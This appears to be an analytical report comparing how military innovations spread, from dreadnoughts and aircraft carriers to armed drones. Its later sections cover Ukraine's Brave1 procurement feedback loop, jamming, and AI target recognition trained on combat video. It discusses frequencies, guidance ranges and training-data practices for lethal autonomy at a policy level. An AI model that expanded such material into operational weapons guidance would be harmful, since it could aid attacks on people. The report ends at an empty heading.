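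Weak industry does not explain every delay, since the refusal at Tsushima was one commander's choice. The US Navy could draw on a strong electrical industry and could have adopted radio in 1899, but it took another 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority on board ship. Larsen (2018), in *Power and Arms*, retells Horowitz's account of a similar failure in France. Between 1850 and 1880, the French navy was first with shell guns, a steam-powered warship, an ironclad and a steel hull, but internal disagreements kept it from building these into its strategy.

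### German assault and defence tactics, 1916–18

The tactics that the German army developed in the First World War are a good example of a method spreading with little new equipment. In December 1916, after the Battle of the Somme, the German high command issued a manual on defence in depth. Commanders were to hold the front trench thinly to reduce losses to artillery, scatter strongpoints behind it and keep reserve divisions further back. The reserves counterattacked once the enemy's infantry had tired and moved ahead of its artillery support. Junior leaders decided on the spot when to retreat, which required training and considerable trust.

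The manual's methods spread unevenly, even within the German army. At Arras in April 1917 the Sixth Army kept its reserves too far back to counterattack in time and lost Vimy Ridge. A week later, other German armies that had prepared their defences in depth stopped a major French offensive on the river Aisne.

The assault tactics took longer to spread. From 1915 Captain Willy Rohr ran an experimental unit whose small squads, armed with light machine guns, grenades and flamethrowers, slipped past strongpoints and left them for later waves. In 1916 other German armies began sending him men to train, who went home as instructors. Even with this direct training inside one country's military, the tactics took about two and a half years to reach the scale of the March 1918 offensive. That attack advanced about 65 kilometres in two weeks, then stalled after about 240,000 German casualties, many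 of them among the best-trained troops.

Similar ideas were already circulating among the Allies. The French captain André Laffargue had published a pamphlet on infiltration in 1915, and historians still dispute whether it influenced the Germans. The British army reorganised its platoons around grenades and light machine guns in February 1917, mainly because of its own experience on the Somme. Defence in depth is a clearer case of copying, since each side read manuals captured from the other. In December 1917, a year after the German manual appeared, the British and French commands both ordered their armies to adopt defence in depth.

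Britain's Fifth Army, short of men and labour, marked out three defensive zones but had barely dug the rearmost. It left much of its infantry in isolated forward posts, which the Germans overran in March 1918. The French Fourth Army did better on 15 July 1918, about 19 months after the manual appeared. It largely emptied its front trenches before the German bombardment and stopped the attack on its main line. American officers had been able to follow the war since 1914, but many of their divisions still attacked in dense formations in the autumn of 1918 and learned to disperse only after heavy losses.

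### The aircraft carrier, 1918

Britain commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, in September 1918. Invention & Technology's *How They Got Planes On Ship* credits the British with developing this type of warship in only five years, mainly in response to German Zeppelin airships. Argus was still on trials at the Armistice, so a planned torpedo attack on the German fleet in harbour never took place.

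The United States and Japan each had an aircraft carrier in service by the end of 1922, four years after Britain, and France followed in 1927. From 1921, a mission of British former naval airmen helped Japan by training its pilots. Britain lost its early lead between 1918, when it handed its naval aircraft to the new Royal Air Force, and 1939, when the navy regained full control of them.

Navies took much longer to learn how to use carriers than to build them. Most admirals in the 1920s expected carriers to scout for battleships and protect them. Two outside pressures helped change that view in Japan. The naval conferences of 1921–22 and 1930 limited Japan's surface warships, which pushed it towards air power, and its naval pilots improved their skills and tactics in combat over China in 1932 and again from 1937, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton*. In April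 1941 Japan grouped its large carriers into one striking force. That December, 23 years after Argus, six of them launched 183 aircraft in the first wave against Pearl Harbor, according to Edwards in the International Journal of Naval History.

Military Strategy Magazine describes the rise of the American aircraft carrier as a turbulent process in which combat forced a promising capability to mature. By late 1943, less than two years after Pearl Harbor, the US Navy was routinely combining several carriers in one force. Japan was by then losing the skill it had shown at Pearl Harbor. It had trained few pilots and kept its veterans at the front until they died, while the Americans sent many of theirs home to teach.

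Only Britain, Japan and the United States had built and operated large carrier fleets by 1945. After the war, several smaller navies bought surplus British carriers. Brazil bought one in 1956, but its navy and air force quarrelled over who should fly from it, and in 1965 the government limited the navy to helicopters. The navy did not regain the right to fly its own aeroplanes until 1998.

### Observers of the Spanish Civil War, 1936–39

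Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union sent tanks, aircraft and crews to Spain. Britain, France and the United States mostly sent attachés and read reports. All six had access to much the same evidence about tanks but drew conflicting lessons from it.

In October 1936, at Seseña near Madrid, Soviet tanks broke through the Nationalist lines, left their infantry behind and had to withdraw. The following March, Italian motorised columns bogged down on wet roads near Guadalajara and came under air attack. Anti-tank guns destroyed light tanks throughout the Spanish Civil War. Many French and British officers concluded that these guns had made tanks too vulnerable to operate far from infantry. The British theorist J. F. C. Fuller, who visited the Nationalist side, objected that the tanks in Spain were too few and too badly handled to prove anything. The German army kept the panzer divisions it had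 begun forming in 1935.

Armies that took part in the Spanish Civil War did not always learn the right lessons. The Soviet Union learned that thin armour was useless against modern guns, and its designers responded with the better-protected T-34. But Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded Soviet tanks in Spain, argued against large independent tank formations, and in November 1939 the Red Army decided to break up its tank corps. It began rebuilding them in 1940, after German panzer divisions had defeated France. Spain was only one cause of the mistake, since Stalin had executed Marshal Tukhachevsky, the leading advocate of massed armour, in 1937, and the tank corps had performed poorly in Poland.

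Officers also drew conflicting lessons about aircraft. Some took the bombing of Guernica and Barcelona as evidence that air raids could break a country's will, while others noticed that Barcelona did not surrender. German fighter pilots learned something more useful in Spain, where in 1938 they settled on a loose formation of four aircraft that let each pilot search the sky instead of concentrating on not hitting his neighbour. The formation cost nothing to adopt, and anyone on the ground could see it. British squadrons still flew mostly in tight threes during the Battle of Britain in 1940, and switched widely to fours only in 1941, after their own losses.

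### Armed drones, 1990s to 2021

*Drones, the Russo-Ukrainian War, and the Future of Armed Conflict* (Renic and Christensen 2024) notes that the United States flew reconnaissance drones over Vietnam from 1964 and that Israel used drones as decoys against Syrian missile sites in 1982. The American Predator flew unarmed missions over Bosnia in 1995. The key demonstration of armed drones came in late 2001, when Predators fired missiles in combat in Afghanistan.

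Armed drones spread slowly at first. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020) reports that only the United States, Britain and Israel had them before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Counts vary with the definition. *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, by the same three authors, counts 18 possessors in total from 2001 to 2019.

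#### Why states acquired them

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), the most thorough statistical study of the spread of armed drones, tracked which countries pursued them and which obtained them from 1994 to 2019. Threats such as terrorism mattered. States that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, much as Brazil had pursued battleships. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference up to 2010, but from 2011 non-democracies became significantly more likely both to pursue them and to obtain them.

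The 2020 article attributes the change to China's arrival as a seller. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement of 1987, restricts exports of missiles and drones that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. The United States applied it strictly. China is not a member and said its export models fell just below the limits. According to the article's full text, which Majalla reprinted, 11 of the 18 new owners had bought from China and only France had bought from the United States. Nine of China's 11 customers were non-democracies in the year they first acquired the drones.

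Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in 2011–19, but only about four times as likely to pursue them, according to ThePrint's report on the underlying paper. The two ratios may not be strictly comparable. If they are, democracies that wanted armed drones had more trouble getting them, which fits the supply explanation well. Adoption-capacity theory largely leaves out whether suppliers are willing to sell.

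Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey was the largest supplier. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65 per cent of them, China 26 per cent and the United States 8 per cent. CNAS attributes Turkey's rise to quick delivery and good publicity from the battlefields of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. It also finds that loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, date from the late 1980s but attracted wide interest only after Azerbaijan used them against Armenia in 2020.

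Combat sped up purchases, partly by boosting weapons' reputations. Renic and Christensen judge that the fame of Turkey's Bayraktar TB2 drone early in the Ukraine war vastly exceeded its military contribution, but that foreign demand still rose significantly. Sellers could also learn from how their weapons were used. An observer quoted in *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You* says that Chinese manufacturers had applied lessons learned to production. The article cites deliveries of 220 Chinese drones to 16 countries over a decade.

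#### Gilli and Gilli's case against easy diffusion

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that fears about the spread of drones were greatly exaggerated. They said that producing advanced weapons requires laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other fields, and that using them requires organisation and infrastructure as well as the aircraft. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft.

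*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (The Diplomat, 2016) reports that one Reaper or Global Hawk, the largest American types, needs 300 to 600 skilled people on the ground, and that the United States attributed 40 per cent of its drone crashes to human error. In the Iraq War of 2003, the Global Hawk flew 3 per cent of surveillance missions and helped to find and destroy 40 per cent of Iraqi tanks, but only because satellites, control centres and strike aircraft could act on its pictures. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, the article argues, worked out how to exploit them fully only after its poor performance against Hezbollah in 2006. Another Diplomat article that year, by the same writers, added that drones were vulnerable to rifle fire and off-the-shelf software.

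*How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*, by Vision of Humanity, counts 16 states using drones in 2018 and 40 in 2023, contrary to a forecast that drone strikes "will not proliferate". Importers did not need to build laboratories, because China and Turkey already had. Buyers also chose simpler aircraft than the Global Hawk. Operators control a standard Turkish TB2 by radio from a nearby ground station, so they need no satellites. Many customers also used their drones against rebels or weak neighbours who could not shoot them down.

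The organisational half of the argument has held up better. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) found that drones in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh remained vulnerable to air defences and jamming and needed support from other forces. Azerbaijan succeeded in 2020 partly because it had that support. It had trained with Turkey beforehand, and it flew old biplanes without crews to make Armenian air defences reveal themselves, then struck those defences with drones and artillery. The 2016 argument about ground crews and satellites hardly applies to the cheap FPV drones later used in large numbers at the front in Ukraine, which were a different class of weapon.

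### Comparing the lags

The lags in the table start at the first demonstration. The dates for competent use are the least certain because they depend on judging when an actor had mastered the innovation.

| Innovation and start date | First adoption elsewhere | Competent use at scale elsewhere | Main demands | Effect of war on the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, 1906 | About 3 years (Germany, United States) | About 8 years (Germany, with 17 ships) | Money, heavy industry, docks | Slowed it, as Britain seized exports |
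| German defence in depth, December 1916 | 1 year (British and French orders) | 19 months (one French army) | Retraining, trust in junior leaders | Sped it up among enemies |
| Aircraft carrier, 1918 | 4 years (United States, Japan) | 23 years (Japan), about 25 (United States) | Money, new careers, new doctrine | Sped up mastery after 1941 |
| Loose fighter formation from Spain, 1938 | No purchase needed | 3 years (Britain) | Retraining | Britain changed after its own losses |
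| Armed drones, 2001 | Under 10 years (Britain, Israel) | 19 years (Azerbaijan) | Money, ground crews, a willing seller | Combat publicity raised sales |

Learning how to use an innovation was the slowest part of adopting it, and fighting sped this up. French and British commanders took a year to order defence in depth while facing the army that had invented it. The US Navy had owned carriers for almost two decades before Pearl Harbor and learned to mass them in under two years after it. British fighter pilots had three years to copy a free improvement and did so once they were losing aircraft because they lacked it. Combatants quickly learned whether each experiment worked, and failure weakened the officers who defended the old methods.

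Countries at peace often acquired new equipment without the methods that made it effective. Brazil did this with battleships and again with a carrier. Britain's Fifth Army did the same with trench zones, even though it was at war. Equipment is easy to photograph, price and order. Methods such as fire control, pilot training or letting a sergeant decide to retreat were harder to see from outside and often threatened someone's position.

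If this pattern holds for Ukraine, armies that only buy FPV drones will take much longer to use them well than armies that fight or train alongside Ukrainians. Japan learned carrier flying from British instructors and overtook Britain within twenty years, which suggests that training matters a great deal even in peacetime.

### Why five cases cannot give a general rule

All five innovations became famous, which biases the sample. It leaves out weapons that impressed people in one war and then disappeared, and methods that nobody copied because they were poor. Historians have studied far more cases, and Ding and Dafoe cite a review of sixty military innovations. Nuclear weapons and suicide bombing alone would complicate the pattern, since nuclear weapons spread slowly among states that feared war and suicide bombing spread through personal contact between armed groups.

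The lags also depend on the start date. Japan took 23 years to master the carrier if the count starts with Argus in 1918, but about a year if it starts in November 1940, when British carrier aircraft crippled Italian battleships at Taranto. Someone arguing that war speeds diffusion could choose the later date, but a skeptic could attribute most of Japan's progress to its peacetime preparation.

The effect of fighting is hard to separate from the effect of threat. Germany and Britain raced to build battleships for eight years while at peace, so fear of a rival can be enough to spread an innovation that mainly needs money. Countries at war also spend more, promote younger officers and accept more risk, any of which could speed adoption. A fair test would compare the same innovation in similar armies, some at war and some at peace. Of the five cases, only the British and French defences of 1917–18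 come close to this, but both armies were at war, and they still got different results.

Some weapons need almost no special method to use, so how fast they spread depends mainly on production. *Terror and Technology From Dynamite to Drones* (Hammes, 2020) reviews the historian Audrey Kurth Cronin's research on how dynamite and the AK-47 rifle spread to armed groups. Of 1,291 reported dynamite bombings, the vast majority happened within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. The rifle spread after factories opened across the Warsaw Pact, in Egypt and in China. An FPV drone used by a small team is more like dynamite in this respect, but an army's system for changing its drones every few weeks is more like the aircraft carrier.

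## How front-line results change the next drone

An army that changes its drones every few weeks needs people to record how the last batch performed, redesign it, approve and pay for the new version, and deliver it. In Ukraine, combat units, about 800 private manufacturers and several state bodies share this work. The best known state body is Brave1, which the Ministry of Digital Transformation set up in early 2023 to connect drone makers with soldiers, investors and officials. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, argued in an interview for RBC-Ukraine's *За рік на Brave1 Market було продано дронів на понад 35 млрд* that without such a platform, each part of the armed forces works with its own makers and no maker can talk to every unit.

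### One cycle at Pokrovsk

Russia began its campaign to take Pokrovsk, a transport hub in eastern Ukraine, in the summer of 2024, and later sent in a new specialised drone unit called Rubikon. *Speed & Scale* (2026), a study by Columbia SIPA graduate students for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, includes a Ukrainian drone operator's account of what followed. Rubikon's pilots worked out that most Ukrainian jammers in the area covered radio frequencies around 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz. They moved their drones to around 3 gigahertz, where those jammers had little effect, and kept changing frequency as bands filled up. The operator's unit lost many people and much equipment.

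The unit then posted an open request on Brave1's online marketplace for help against drones that change frequency. Within a month, new jammers covering a much wider range of frequencies had reached the front. Columbia SIPA concludes that these jammers cancelled out Rubikon's advantage, though it relies mainly on one operator's account.

### Recording hits and misses

FPV drones film their own attacks, and Ukraine rewards units for submitting the footage. Under a scheme called ePoints, Brave1 verifies video of a strike, and the unit receives points to spend on equipment in the online store Brave1 Market. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. The state verified about 820,000 strikes on video in 2025. Developers also use combat footage to train guidance software.

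Petrov's *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* lists 12 points for causing a casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. By November 2026 Ukraine's National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points, equivalent to $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). That makes one point worth about $115, so a casualty earns a unit roughly $1,400, enough for three or four FPV drones. The Kyiv School of Economics cites a military estimate that damaging one target cost about $850 on average in 2025, so a successful unit can replace what it used and have money left over.

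The General Staff changes the point values to suit its strategy, and its officers meet Brave1's leaders weekly to discuss them. In August 2025 a tank was worth only 8 points and a drone pilot 25, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Units also earn points for reconnaissance, for deliveries and for evacuating wounded soldiers with ground robots. At least some soldiers pay little attention to the scores. In the Australian Naval Institute's *Ukraine's innovative online supply shop*, one said that drone pilots would not even know theirs.

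Points reward success, but manufacturers also need to learn why drones miss. Soldiers post public reviews on Brave1 Market, and a soldier who buys equipment for his unit told Forces News that some also phone the manufacturer, even late at night. Brave1 also sends specialists to the front to ask soldiers what they need and passes the answers to manufacturers.

### Changing the design

Estimates of how long a redesign takes range from days to months. Columbia SIPA describes makers returning updated equipment to the front within days, while the Kyiv School of Economics describes a cycle of combat testing and modification that adapts existing weapons within months. The two probably refer to different kinds of changes, since fitting a different radio is much quicker than designing a new aircraft.

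Radio links have changed especially often. In 2023 most FPVs used two frequency bands, 868 and 915 megahertz. Molloy reports that by 2025 their frequencies ranged from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. So each side needed many more jammers, and gaps in jamming coverage remained along the front.

Units also modify drones themselves, because the front changes too quickly for them to keep sending equipment back to the maker. Many companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers, run workshops that repair and adapt the equipment they receive. In 2025 a research company in the Kraken regiment launched two products of its own in four months.

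Brave1 offers grants of 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias, or about $11,000 to $180,000, for ideas that need more development. A Brave1 executive told Columbia SIPA that 87 per cent of funded projects had moved up at least one step on a standard scale of technical maturity. As few as a quarter are integrated into the army.

Remote piloting is one of the successes. Many pilots used to sit next to their antennas, where a Russian FPV could find them. In mid-2025 Brave1 began focusing on systems that let a pilot connect from a distant bunker. A year later, Hrytseniuk said, remote piloting had become standard for interceptors and was spreading to bombers.

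### Approval, purchase and delivery

Before the army can buy a weapon through ordinary channels, officials must codify it, which means entering it in the state's catalogue of military supplies. Until March 2026, codification also required confirmation that the army urgently needed the weapon. The Ministry of Defence dropped that condition to get weapons from workshops to the front faster.

Units can now also order a drone that no one has built yet. They set more than 17 parameters, such as the type of link, payload and flight time, and Brave1 Market looks for makers that can meet them. Makers that offer identical specifications then compete on price. The service covers ordinary FPVs, fibre-optic FPVs and fixed-wing interceptors, and units can order models that officials have not yet codified, according to Delo.ua's *Військові зможуть замовляти дрони під конкретні завдання через Brave1 Market*.

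Units can also get drones without using points. A second online store, DOT-Chain Defence, has stricter rules and works more like normal state purchasing, with the Defence Procurement Agency handling contracts, payment and transport. Many units also buy directly from manufacturers. Since March 2026, combat data has shaped the agency's central orders as well. Officials used to compile drone requests by hand, but the ministry's software now generates them from battlefield results.

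In Brave1 Market's first year, from August 2025, more than 400 units ordered $1 billion of equipment with points and received about 500,000 items, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence (*Troops have placed $1 billion in orders in the first year*). Units ordered more than 590,000 drones there in the first nine months of 2026 (Компьютерное Обозрение, *Понад 590 тис БпЛА замовлено через Brave1 Market з початку року*, 2026). By October, one in five drones the procurement agency bought reached troops through DOT-Chain Defence, which more than 500 units were using (Mukhina, *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine’s online arms store for front-line units didn’t exist*, 2026).

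Even so, Brave1 Market supplies a smaller share of Ukraine's drones than its reputation abroad suggests. Its orders come to about 65,000 drones a month, whereas Ukrainian forces were already using more than 200,000 a month in 2025, by Molloy's count. Columbia SIPA found that formations at corps level and below still obtained the vast majority of their systems independently.

Delivery took several months before the marketplace opened, according to Forces News. The average had fallen to ten days by August 2025, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025), and to about eight days by November 2026, according to a later report by Mukhina. The eight-day figure covers only items in stock, and other orders can take much longer. By the end of January 2026, units had ordered 240,000 drones with points and received just over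 160,000, according to ArmyInform's *Troops Have Ordered 240,000 Drones Using Combat Points Through Brave1 Market* (2026).

These delivery times measure only the last step of the iteration cycle, though they are often mistaken for the whole cycle. A unit that receives an unchanged drone in eight days has only been resupplied quickly. The full cycle took about a month at Pokrovsk and probably takes several months for larger changes.

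Money limits the system more than factory space does. Ukraine's defence industry could have produced about $35 billion of equipment in 2025, according to the head of its trade association, but the state expected to buy only $12 billion to $12.5 billion.

Russian forces then respond. Columbia SIPA estimates that they can adopt a technology less than three months after its first use in the war. Kostiuk and colleagues divide the first four years of drone development into eight phases averaging six months. A Ukrainian maker therefore has perhaps one or two chances to improve a design before the conditions it was built for change.

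### Russia's specialised units and commercial firms

Rubikon puts under one command much of the work that Ukraine spreads across hundreds of units and firms. It combines research, testing, tactics and the training of hand-picked pilots, and has grown to about 5,000 people. Its members can try a new frequency, see the result and teach others what they learned without going through a separate agency. At Pokrovsk it was better trained and equipped than ordinary Russian brigades, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast the rest of the army adapts.

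For much of its other equipment, the Russian state lets outsiders develop designs and then pays to mass-produce the ones that work. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) traces this pattern in the Molniya, the type of drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Volunteer engineers first built it in garages from foam, plywood and commercial electronics, and reports of its use in combat began in May 2024. The government then financed larger-scale production and put a company called Sudoplatov in charge of it. By September 2025, Russian forces were launching about 2,200 of the twin-engined second version in a month.

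In the same month they launched about 400 Lancets, a more sophisticated drone with a similar role. A Lancet costs around $50,000, while the first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300.

The Lancet's maker, ZALA Aero, sells drones to both civilian and military buyers. Energy companies use them to inspect infrastructure, and emergency services use them to find fires. These customers bring in revenue, and their flights test the company's cameras and software in more varied conditions than a closed military programme can. Bondar infers that the civilian and military drones share the same onboard software.

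Kronshtadt, a maker of large reconnaissance and strike drones, relied on state contracts. In 2021 it presented a plan for an aircraft that would control up to ten smaller drones, but Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. Ukrainian forces repeatedly shot down its Orion drone, and by August 2025 industry observers expected the company to go bankrupt. Bondar concludes that firms with both kinds of customer integrate AI most successfully. The comparison supports this only weakly, because Kronshtadt's aircraft were also bigger and more complicated, making them harder to replace and more exposed to sanctions on parts.

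Private drone schools also give Russia feedback. They add new models to their courses sooner than state schools do, and pilots who test these models at length in training can tell the engineers what goes wrong. Russia has also moved from building a single comprehensive command system to building small programs for particular tasks, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*.

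The main difference between the two countries is who chooses the drones. Ukrainian units choose among competing products, and their choices determine how the state spends part of its money. Russian officials choose a design after it has proved effective and then order it in bulk. Ukraine's method probably tests more designs, while Russia's makes it easier to build one design in very large numbers.

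### Why the loop is worth more than the drone

A simple model shows how much the length of the cycle matters. Suppose a drone starts with a value of 1, meaning how useful it is against current defences. Each completed cycle improves it by 10 per cent, and enemy countermeasures reduce its value by 8 per cent every quarter. After two years, or eight quarters, its value is:

1.10ⁿ × 0.92⁸

Here n is the number of cycles the army has completed. Both percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements.

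| Iteration cycle | Updates in two years | Value after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 8 | 1.10 |
| Six months | 4 | 0.75 |
| One year | 2 | 0.62 |
| Two years | 1 | 0.56 |
| Never updated | 0 | 0.51 |

Even the army with the three-month cycle gains only about 1 per cent a quarter, because the enemy cancels most of each improvement. At these rates it must update its drone about every 3.4 months to stay level. The army with the two-year cycle loses almost half its drone's value, though each of its updates is as good as anyone else's.

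The bottom row shows a country that buys the drone and never changes it. It starts with the same weapon as the seller, but after two years the seller's version is worth more than twice as much. The buyer could narrow the gap by replacing its drones with the seller's current version after a year. Their value would fall to 0.72 in the first year, return to 1.05 with the replacement, and fall to 0.75 by the end of the second. Unlike a feedback loop of the buyer's own, this works only while the seller is willing to sell and the buyer's enemy uses countermeasures similar to those the seller faces.

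How fast a drone loses value depends heavily on the enemy. If countermeasures reduce its value by only 2 per cent a quarter, a drone that nobody updates keeps 85 per cent of its value after two years. A government fighting rebels who have no jammers is in roughly that position, and so is an armed group attacking poorly defended targets. For them, copying the product may be enough. The feedback loop becomes essential when the opponent also adapts.

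The model also overstates the benefit of very short cycles. It implies that monthly updates would make the drone about five times as valuable after two years, which is not believable. Engineers usually find the easy improvements first, and a month may be too short to tell whether a change worked. A slow army could in principle catch up with one large improvement, but to match eight small ones, that improvement would have to more than double the drone's value, and the army would have fought with an outdated weapon until it arrived.

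CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* examines how Russia kept redesigning the Iranian Shahed drone. It concludes that advantage increasingly depends more on being able to change a weapon after it enters combat than on starting with the most advanced design. Kostiuk and colleagues draw a similar lesson from Ukraine's ground robots.

Some Ukrainian working habits would be hard for other armies to copy. For example, soldiers order equipment and report on it from their personal phones, which Columbia SIPA considers incompatible with how the US handles classified information. Ukraine accepts the risk that Russia will learn something from the system because it values speed more. Middle Eastern countries may also struggle to copy such arrangements quickly, according to DroneXL's (2026) summary of a New York Times report.

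### Where the loop breaks

Ukraine has so many types of drone that soldiers and officials talk of a "zoo". Brave1's catalogue lists more than 3,000 products of all kinds. Each model may need its own spare parts, training and repairs, and a lesson about one model's radio does not automatically improve another's. Molloy reports that the industry has begun to move towards standard, modular designs, but custom ordering adds variety because every unit can ask for something slightly different. Ukraine has not settled the balance between the variety an army needs to find good designs and the uniformity it needs to build them cheaply.

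Reports from the front also vary in quality. On the system linked to DOT-Chain, any soldier can review equipment, even without having bought or used it. Brave1 Market generally limits reviews to items that units have purchased or that the store stocks, which makes the reviews more reliable but leaves out equipment that units get elsewhere.

Counting hits can also mislead. Suppose units launch 1,000 drones of one model and hit 300 targets, and launch 4,000 of another and hit 600. The second model has twice as many confirmed hits, but each launch of the first is twice as likely to succeed. Buyers need to know the number of launches, including those that jamming stopped, but crews earn no points for reporting failures.

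Crew skill distorts the results in a similar way. About 400 units take part in the points scheme, and the top 50 account for roughly 70 per cent of recorded strikes. A drone that the best crews prefer will therefore look good in the data even if an average crew would do better with another. Those crews also earn more points and can buy more equipment, while weaker units fall further behind and have to look for money elsewhere. This may be a sensible way to use scarce drones, but it means makers learn most about what already successful units need.

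The requirement for video probably favours targets that are easy to film. A vehicle burning in an open field is easier to confirm than a strike on soldiers inside a bunker, and a jammer that makes an enemy drone miss may leave nothing to film. If makers design drones to earn points, they will put more effort into ones that produce clear footage.

The size of this bias is unclear. The ministry planned to widen the scheme by giving points to air defence crews, army aviation and snipers, and to adjust scores for target distance, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage*. Those changes could correct some gaps, although every new category still needs a form of proof that officials can check.

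Official priorities can also lag behind the front. Brave1 follows a list of about 70 technology priorities written by the General Staff, at some distance from the fighting. Drones entered official purchasing about a year after units began using them widely, and Brave1 was later slow to add ground robots to its catalogue. Kostiuk and colleagues found the same delay in defence against drones, where units often worked out new methods before formal purchasing could respond.

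Much of what armies learn from the feedback loop applies only to one place. Rob Lee, a researcher at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told The New York Times that units need different drones depending on their sector of the front. A change that improves results by 10 per cent near Pokrovsk could make no difference a few hundred kilometres away, where the enemy jams different frequencies or the ground offers more cover. The problem is greater for armies abroad. The jammers that reached Pokrovsk targeted frequencies that Rubikon's pilots had chosen a few weeks earlier, and an army facing a different opponent would first have to find out which frequencies that opponent uses.

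## How combat footage becomes onboard autonomy

A drone that can finish its attack without a radio link is less vulnerable to jamming, so both armies have put guidance software on their drones. Much of Ukraine's software is trained on video that earlier drones recorded at the front. People label the video, developers use it to train a model, and drones carrying the model record more video for training.

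### Why jamming led to onboard software

A drone pilot's radio link is weakest near the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with small jammers that cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the link fails during the final approach, according to CSIS's 2025 study of Ukrainian autonomy. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too, and a hill or building can block the signal without any jamming. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, and a truck travelling at 50 kilometres an hour moves 30 to 40 metres in that time. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots typically reach 30 to 50 per cent.

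Terminal guidance helps against jamming because it only has to cover a short distance. A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law guides a drone over the last 500 to 1,000 metres without a link, according to *The Fourth Law* by Ukraine's Arms Monitor. The pilot can choose a target from outside the range of a small jammer and let the software fly the rest of the way. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by using a cable for the link.

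Longer-range jamming creates demand for more advanced autonomy, particularly automatic target recognition. If the video fails several kilometres out, the pilot never sees a target to choose, and the drone is wasted unless its software can find one. According to CSIS, the range of Ukrainian recognition software has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in the best conditions.

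Drones sent deep into Russia must also cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. They rely on visual navigation with stored satellite images, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026). One such drone, the Lyutyi, is reportedly behind most successful strikes on Russian oil refineries. In 2025 CSIS found that its operators still flew the final approach mainly by hand. By June 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switch to autonomous control for the final approach.

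Russia also has an incentive to build autonomy into its drones, since Ukraine jams them. The Jetson Orin processor found in Russia's Molniya drones is also in the German-made Vector reconnaissance drones that Ukraine uses. Both armies can buy similar computing power, so any lasting advantage is more likely to come from better training data and faster updates.

### From drone video to a labelled dataset

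Most of Ukraine's official training data comes from DELTA, the defence ministry's battle-management system, which shows information from drones, satellites, sensors and soldiers on a shared digital map. DELTA has more than 200,000 users, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *From Civilian Science to Operational Impact* (2026). CSIS reports that the system handles tens of terabytes of data a day.

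The Avengers project turns this material into training data. It began in 2022 as a volunteer effort to track Russian vehicles with fixed cameras along main roads. The volunteers trained models on that footage, but the models became much less useful after Russian forces withdrew from northern Ukraine and vehicles stopped driving freely past the cameras. The team then turned to drone video, in which objects were smaller and appeared from many heights and angles.

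To make a training example, a person marks and names each object in a video frame. Volunteers and private firms did much of this work, so Avengers wrote common rules that cover matters such as image resolution and season. Without such rules, one team might label wrecked tanks as tanks while another ignores them, and the model would learn from contradictory examples. Avengers also keeps a separate set of images for testing, because a model can do well on images it has already seen and fail on new ones. For a given tank, the test set includes examples in different colours, hidden in bushes or covered by an anti-drone net.

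The dataset now contains more than 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry, Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. It also holds sensor data covering millions of object detections (Livingstone 2026, *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). The frame count probably overstates the variety, since neighbouring frames from one video are nearly identical. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's Exclusive War Data Trains AI* traces the frames to "tens of thousands" of combat flights, which would mean about 50 to 500 frames per flight. The number of flights better indicates how many different situations a model has been trained on.

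Ukrainian companies can train AI models on the dataset through a platform called Avengers Labs. They must apply and have no ties to Russia, according to *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. The platform is also open to partner countries, and Britain was the first to join. Developers send in their code and train their models inside the ministry's system, but they cannot copy the footage. The ministry removes identifying details and releases the data after a delay to protect soldiers who are still fighting.

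Under this arrangement, a company leaves with a trained model but has to come back for fresh data when the model goes out of date. The ministry therefore keeps some control over the data, the most valuable part of the system, even after the software has left the country. Because of the delay, every model also starts out somewhat behind current conditions at the front.

### How much the software detects

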